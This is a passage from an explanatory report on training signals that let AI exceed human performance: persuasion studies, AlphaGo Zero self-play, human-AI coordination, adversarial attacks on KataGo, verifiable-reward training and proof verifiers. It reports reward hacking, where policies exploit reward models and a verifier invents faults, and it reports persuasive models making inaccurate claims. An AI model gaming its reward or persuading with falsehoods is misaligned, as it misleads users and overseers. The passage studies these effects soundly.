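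Persuasive models made more claims, and accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. This is close to what Wentworth's objection predicts, because the reward measured changes of opinion and participants could not easily check each claim. But the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling the largest open model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

### Did a reward model beat the champion debaters?

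*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added the human persuaders that the 2025 study lacked. AI models and several groups of people, including debaters and canvassers, tried to change participants' minds on ten British policy questions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

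| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

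When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra donations had also disappeared when the researchers repeated the donation test after about four and a half months.

This is a much stronger case of surpassing people than the Reddit summaries, because the humans were experts with good reasons to try hard. But the described methods include no reward model for persuasion, or anything else that scored individual replies. The researchers used commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the opinion experiments they told the models to argue with facts and evidence. Human responses helped choose that strategy, since the instruction had worked best of the eight tested in 2025.

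The developers' training may have supplied a relevant signal. In the 2025 study, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the base model stage were 3.5 points apart in persuasion. That is more than the researchers' own reward model added to any group of models. Developers don't publish enough about this training to show whether rewards for generally helpful answers also made the models persuasive. The result therefore can't show that a signal for persuasion took models past people, and the models may not have needed one.

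Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

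## How does self-play define "better" in games?

The rules of a board game determine which attempt is better, so a program can play both sides and learn from the result without a human judge. The experiments on summaries and persuasion relied on people's reactions instead.

DeepMind's AlphaGo relied only partly on self-play. One of its networks first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, a version known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it started from random moves and learned from little more than the rules.

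### The AlphaGo Zero loop

For each board position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network outputs a set of probabilities, p, for the possible moves and a value, v. The value estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest

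Q + c × P × √N_all / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier visits to it, N_all is the number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so Q matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates Q for every move on the way there.

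The program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. Suppose the network gave a quiet move a probability of 40% and a sacrifice 5%, but the positions after the sacrifice turn out to be good. The search might use 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the sacrifice, raising the sacrifice's probability to 75%. These search probabilities, π, usually lead to much stronger play than the network's original probabilities.

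When the game ends, the rules give a result, z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The network trains on positions from recent games to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p)

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value towards the result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards the search's, so the sacrifice rises from 5% towards 75%. A language model copies people with the same kind of loss, but AlphaGo Zero copies its own search, which plays better than the network does alone. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, so it again has something better to copy.

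After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced the previous best on both sides of the self-play games.

### A judge that keeps learning

The value output is a learned judge, much like a reward model. It is needed because the search has to compare unfinished games, and the rules only give a score for finished ones. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.6, meaning an 80% chance of winning. The term (z − v)² is 0.16 if the player wins and 2.56 if the player loses. Over many similar positions, the loss is lowest when v equals the average result, so 0.6 is the best estimate only if the player wins from such positions 80% of the time.

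AlphaGo Zero's judge trains on the latest 500,000 games, which contain the positions that recent policies reach. If it overrates some kind of position, the search steers games towards such positions, the player it favours starts losing, and those losses lower the estimate. The reward model for summaries got no such correction while the policy trained, because it had learned from a fixed set of comparisons. A judge trained once on people's opinions of Go positions would have the same problem.

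This works only if the opponent can punish the mistake, and in self-play the opponent uses the same judge.

### Why an equal opponent gives a useful signal

A beginner who plays a champion loses almost every game, so the results hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. On the Elo scale, a player who improves by 10 points goes from winning 50% of games against an equal opponent to winning about 51.4%. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, the same improvement raises the win rate from 0.99% to about 1.05%. The increase against the equal opponent is about 25 times as large, which makes it much easier to detect.

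In self-play, a system plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is equally skilled at every level. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how each small improvement raised the quality of the self-play games, which then trained a more accurate network. Having an equal opponent helps even at the start of training, because when two players move at random, one of them still wins. AlphaGo Zero therefore didn't need the near-human start in Linus Lee's claim.

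The win-or-loss signal in self-play persists when the two players are equal, unlike the signal from a discriminator that tells human from machine. Two equal Go players each win half their games on average, but every game still has a winner and a loser.

### From random moves to superhuman play

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat it by 100 games to 0 under the time controls of the match against Lee Sedol. In a second run, with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. It then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals online by 60 games to 0.

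| Program | Training began with human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master also used handcrafted features of the board, so its defeat doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same type of network to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The network trained on human games was the stronger player at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. Choosing between them by similarity to professionals would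 therefore have selected the weaker player.

It is less clear which network evaluated positions better. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network better predicted who won professional games, but in the paper's results table that network has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

These runs fit Linus Lee's word "rapidly" if we count days, but three days of computer time included 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

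A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how far ahead such programs are. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, took on KataGo, a leading open-source program that also learns by self-play. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points at the start. 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Under those limits, KataGo's lead over the best human seems to be around two stones, although three games can't measure it precisely.

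### What AlphaZero added

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether AlphaGo Zero's method worked beyond Go by applying nearly the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the new program, AlphaZero, estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. It also did not use rotated and reflected boards, because chess is not symmetrical, and it updated one network continuously instead of testing each version against the previous best. The researchers used the same settings for every game, except for one that controlled random exploration.

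AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute its success to the network, which concentrated the search on promising lines.

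AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate its games, so four hours of training amounted to more than two years of work for a single chip. The reported time for overtaking AlphaGo Lee at Go also changed, from eight hours in the 2017 paper to 30 in DeepMind (2018).

### What the games provided

Self-play needed exact rules in all three games. The search needs them to determine which moves are legal and what position follows each one, and training needs them to give each game a definite result. In Go, human scoring rules don't give a clear result if play stops before the borders of each territory are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position.

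It also needed a fast simulator. If a game lasts about 200 moves, then 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations a move come to roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, which is more attempts than any physical robot could make.

Finally, the games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players alternate sides, some strategy is guaranteed to at least break even on average against any opponent. A program that finds this strategy by playing itself will therefore do so even against opponents it has never met. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Either habit works between people who share it, but if one steps left and the other steps right, they block each other.

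### Playing with people instead of against them

Success in self-play may not carry over to games with other players when the game isn't two-player zero-sum. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres, and they need one another's help to get it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an earlier program, DORA, that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman at a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone other than copies of itself.

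*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) studied the same problem in a simple version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks make and serve soup together. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with such a model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agents trained with a human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner did. An agent has little reason to learn this if its partner always behaves as it would.

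Researchers often train an agent with many different partners to prepare it for new ones, but this doesn't help much if none of them behaves like the person the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a human player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied group of partners kept adding onions anyway, which produced mixed soups worth nothing. Its training partners had pursued the game's score, so it had never played with one who preferred tomatoes. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also find that variety among partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones.

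For Diplomacy, researchers went back to using human data. They trained a model to imitate human players, then penalised the program for moving away from that model, using KL divergence as RLHF does, to keep its play close to what human allies expect. Earlier work had found that this method could predict people's moves at least as well as plain imitation while playing much better. The same line of research led to Cicero, a program from Meta that also negotiates with people in writing.

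Agents have since become good partners in some settings. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four agents. In one kitchen, they scored higher on average with one of the agents than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested agents with 119 people and found that one that adapted to its partner's strategy outscored two earlier kinds of agent. The researchers limited how often the agents could act, so the adaptive agent's advantage did not come from superhuman speed.

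In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported a more surprising result in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They had language models write game strategies as computer programs and refine them using only self-play results. These strategies beat earlier methods on two cooperation benchmarks, including a newer version of Overcooked. For the cooperative card game Hanabi, the models also received human players' conventions in writing, and they then outperformed earlier methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot.

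This is probably because a language model has already learned a lot about how people do things, so its first attempts resemble what a stranger might do. Starting close to human play was unnecessary in Go, but it seems to matter again here because an agent cannot learn from a game's score which of several equally good habits its partner will have.

Many of these studies use other programs in place of human partners, which may make the agents look better than they are. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study to test whether the rankings stay the same with people.

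### Losing to a weak player

Go meets all the conditions for self-play, yet programs that easily beat professionals still have a weakness that amateurs can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by forming a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounding KataGo's ring of stones. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps predicting a win until it is too late. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

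The attacker learned from the same signal as KataGo, the result of each game, but its opponent was always a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training therefore rewarded whatever beat that particular program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the network's design was to blame. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. More search makes the victim stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at about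 64 visits (search simulations) a move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 network, different attacker | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds against attackers, different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
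| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped. Practice on ring positions stopped the original attack completely, and defended programs were harder to beat when they searched deeply. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But it had needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it attacked. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, with differences that a human player would find trivial. The exception was the attack that won 91% of the time, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

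Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against an equal that reasons the same way may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* says that all current neural Go programs badly misjudge the same final positions. That would explain why ordinary self-play never fixed the problem. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, so the program never loses a game that would correct its evaluation.

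KataGo has kept training since those tests. By November 2026 its public run had produced more than 106 million games and had switched to transformer networks. According to the project's website, the networks' ratings may be slightly inflated because they play only one another.

Self-play doesn't always leave such gaps. *GARIP* (2026) distinguishes games in which strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, from games in which they don't. In a board game without such cycles, ordinary self-play produced the policy that was hardest to exploit, and a newly trained attacker won only 25% of games against it. In a different game, the most robust policies came from methods that kept each new version close to a reference policy that changed during training.

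Ordinary matches are a poor way to find these weaknesses. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two agents for a digital card game played each other nearly evenly, but their results differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per agent, so the exact gap is uncertain.

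## What changes when an outcome can be checked?

A Go program learns from wins and losses, which are determined by the rules and not by anyone's opinion of its play. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, considered what would have happened if AlphaGo had learned from people's opinions instead. Developers would train a reward model on perhaps 100,000 human choices between pairs of board positions, and the program would learn to reach positions that the model scores highly. Karpathy called such a reward model a "vibe check" and didn't expect it to produce interesting results in Go.

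One reason was that people can misjudge who will win from a given position. Karpathy thought a different problem was much worse. Training would soon find positions that score very high by accident, because they are unlike any in the comparisons. The same happens with language models, which may start to answer "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to rate it excellent. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

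The Go experiment is hypothetical, but other results support both reasons. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, the network that better matched professionals' moves was the weaker player. When OpenAI heavily optimised a summarisation model, its summaries got worse while their predicted reward kept rising. KataGo still misjudges rings of stones even though it learns from games it loses, so a judge trained only on opinions would probably have more blind spots.

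But the forecast for Go seems too pessimistic. Training on human judgments made OpenAI's summaries better than those the Reddit posters wrote themselves, and it helped T-REX outperform its best demonstration in most games. Karpathy accepts that picking the best of several poems is easier than writing a good one, which is the mechanism behind such results. A Go program trained on human judgments would probably have surpassed the players it copied, then stalled when its judges could no longer tell which position was better. AlphaGo Zero finished about 2,000 Elo points above the program that beat the European champion, and it is hard to see how human judgments could have guided it that far.

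Karpathy also listed tasks with no obvious objective reward, including summarising an article, telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python. Rewriting code doesn't really belong on that list, because a developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In January 2025, five months after Karpathy's post, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a large-scale demonstration of training on tests of this kind.

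### Sixteen attempts at one question

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Kyars (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, defines it broadly enough to include the results of running code and formal proof checks as well as known answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without any demonstrations of reasoning. Each round of training goes as follows:

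1. The policy writes 16 attempts at a question, each with its reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format.
2. A program checks every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of test cases. Attempts also earn a reward for following the format.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
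4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in the others less probable, with a limit on how much any one update can gain.

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rare.

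If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the question. A policy that solves a problem once in ten tries will have at least one success in about 81% of groups. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, that falls to 1.6%. Training therefore depends on a policy that already succeeds sometimes, which is another form of Linus Lee's near-human start. Guo and colleagues say that their base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for training to select from.

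An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This is hard when the answer runs to thousands of tokens and the reward comes only at the end. The group's average reward replaces this network, but every token in a correct attempt then gets equal credit, including any mistakes the policy later recovered from.

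DeepSeek could also relax the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. By the earlier formula for the ideal policy, one extra point of reward at that β could multiply an answer's relative probability by e^1000, so the penalty imposed effectively no limit. With a reward model, a penalty this weak would likely lead to high-scoring nonsense, but a program that compares the final number with the correct one is just as accurate when the reasoning is strange.

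Over 10,400 steps the policy made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final score is well above the average human entrant's, but not necessarily above the best. The policy's reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

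### Why DeepSeek kept reward models away from reasoning

Guo and colleagues decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required more compute and complicated the process. Their reasoning is similar to Karpathy's argument, but DeepSeek had an alternative to neural reward models.

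DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with rewards that covered only what a rule could test. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning because the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was readable. When the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. The model was also limited at writing and answering open questions. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers brought back reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training risked reward hacking.

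The finished model outranked 96.3% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. Guo and colleagues predict that machines trained this way will surpass people at any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, however complex people find it. Their prediction is similar to Lee's claim but sets a stricter condition on the signal.

### The verifier's law and signals from the world

Wei turned the same idea into a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

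- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Developers can often raise a task's score on this list by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. One of Wei's examples is Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes and tests solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Machine-learning researchers normally want a system to do well on problems it didn't train on, but that isn't necessary when the goal is to solve one open problem.

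As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers rarely adopt a benchmark they can't check, as Wei also points out, so this sample provides little evidence about other tasks. Wei's claim also depends heavily on the condition that a task is "possible to solve". Computers could have checked a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, long before any model could write one, so the signal was available but there were no good attempts to reward.

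Many important outcomes also cannot be checked quickly. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to draw rewards from such outcomes anyway. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe on paper with a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Only the second reward is "grounded", because it measures a consequence. Other grounded signals include exam results, resting heart rate and the measured strength of a material. They argue that judging actions in advance usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the judge undervalues. The ceiling therefore depends on what judges can appreciate, which may be well above what they can do themselves. So the argument is compatible with OpenAI's model-written summaries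 beating human-written ones.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine signals like heart rate, sleep and steps taken to serve a goal such as "improve my fitness". The user's satisfaction would help to adjust the network, so it would also be a learned reward model, but one that works from measurements. The earlier persuasion experiment had a grounded reward by their definition, since it measured how far people's opinions moved, and choosing replies by that reward made the open models less accurate. A real consequence can still be the wrong thing to measure. It can also take a long time to appear, as with the carbon dioxide levels that Silver and Sutton suggest using to reward a science agent.

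Karpathy has since become more sceptical of reward functions in general. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he calls them "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and thinks people learn in more powerful ways that nobody has yet reproduced. He still expects this kind of training to keep growing, and sees promise in environments where a model can act and observe the results.

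### From a silver medal to a perfect score

Mathematics has exact answers, and every step of a proof written in a formal language can be checked exactly. That makes it the best test of these arguments outside games. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems worth 42 points in total.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in 2024, as NUS News notes in *Experience beats knowledge*. It first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Silver and Sutton write that it then generated 100 million more, about a thousand times as many, through reinforcement learning with a formal proof system. They also say that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

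In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the lightest of three new models from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored all 42 points in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished. RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers graded its answers. An investor who gave the problems to four other leading models said they all scored 42 too.

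Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The best models had therefore gone from a silver-medal score to matching the best contestants in two years, but a test with a maximum score can't show whether they had surpassed them. Neither news report describes how RedNote or Huawei trained its system, so only AlphaProof's result clearly comes from training with a proof checker.

### Results that people had not reached

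Research problems have no maximum score, and in autumn 2026 AI solved several that mathematicians had worked on for decades. One was how few operations are needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reached about n^2.371. Many expected the exponent to fall to 2 eventually.

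*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Several mathematicians soon re-proved or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives the method in full. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better. The proof shows that a better algorithm could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports rebuilding the Lean proof and passing it through two separate checkers.

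If experts had scored early attempts by how promising they looked, they might well have favoured work towards an exponent of 2. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so the experts' expectations don't affect the result.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) says that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

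A proof checker leaves people to judge only whether the formal theorem means what it is claimed to mean. OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of five, reviewed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* and found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test was slightly too weak to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A policy trained on the weaker theorem would have earned full reward without having to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory.

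OpenAI's unchecked work shows how much the checker contributes. Maier notes that the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October because of a sign error, and that none of them had a formal proof.

These results are strong evidence that AI can surpass people in a field with exact checks, but weaker evidence that training on those checks is the reason. A checker can supply the reward during training, as it did for AlphaProof, or it can sort good attempts from bad when people use the finished model. The published Lean proofs document only the second use. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that OpenAI credited the October result to an unnamed internal model, so it is unclear what signals the model was trained on.

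### A verifier for written proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Rewarding the final answer doesn't help much either, because many problems ask only for a proof, and a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a reward model to judge proofs, although DeepSeek had avoided reward models for reasoning ten months earlier.

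They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and paired a sample of these with scores from mathematicians. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A second language model, the verifier, learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was

1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|

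This left a loophole. If a mathematician gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could also give 0.5, cite a fault that didn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed it with a "meta-verifier", trained on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports. It rates whether the reported faults are real and justify the verifier's score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating. An invented fault can now reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself supplied those ratings.

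The model that writes the proofs then trains on the verifier's scores. It also has to assess its own work, and its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of its self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof can earn a reward of 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This creates an incentive to look for mistakes and fix them before finishing.

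As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check any faults it reported. A proof received a low score if enough reports were confirmed, and a score of 1 if none were. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

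At its most thorough, the finished system revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of the system's own checks. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But extra checks add nothing if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw at all, because repeating checks, like pooling human judgments, removes only mistakes that vary from one judgment to the next.

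The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded both, which makes these results more convincing than the system's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems. The final version of the verifier that had supplied the system's training reward graded those 91. The hardest Olympiad problems remained difficult for the system.

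So a learned judge can take a model past the best human entrants in a competition, which Karpathy's argument might seem to rule out. The proof judge had two advantages that the reward model for OpenAI's summaries lacked. Experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid, and the researchers kept updating the judge as the policy improved.

### Rubrics and language-model judges

The three-level scale for proofs is a simple rubric, a written list of what earns marks. Developers can write a more detailed rubric for each task. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for advising urgent care, three for asking about current medicines and two for avoiding jargon. A language model reads the answer, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. An answer that meets the first two gets 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8.

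A rubric replaces the vague question of how good an answer is with several narrower ones that a judge can answer more consistently. But a program can't tell whether a sentence advises urgent care, so a language model has to decide, and it learned to read such sentences from human text and ratings. The rubric's author also has to anticipate what a good answer contains, so an answer that is better in an unexpected way earns no extra points. Silver and Sutton describe this limit.

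Without a rubric, a language model can still choose the better of two answers. Guo and colleagues built DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward this way. They showed each pair of answers to an earlier DeepSeek model four times, randomising the order because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. They averaged the four judgments, dropped pairs where the difference was small, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. They then trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs, so it imitated the earlier model's preferences, which came partly from people's.

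In the stage that included this reward, the model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on the mathematics examination rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. ArenaHard also uses a language model as its judge, so the gain shows that the policy had learned what such judges prefer, which may not match what people find helpful.

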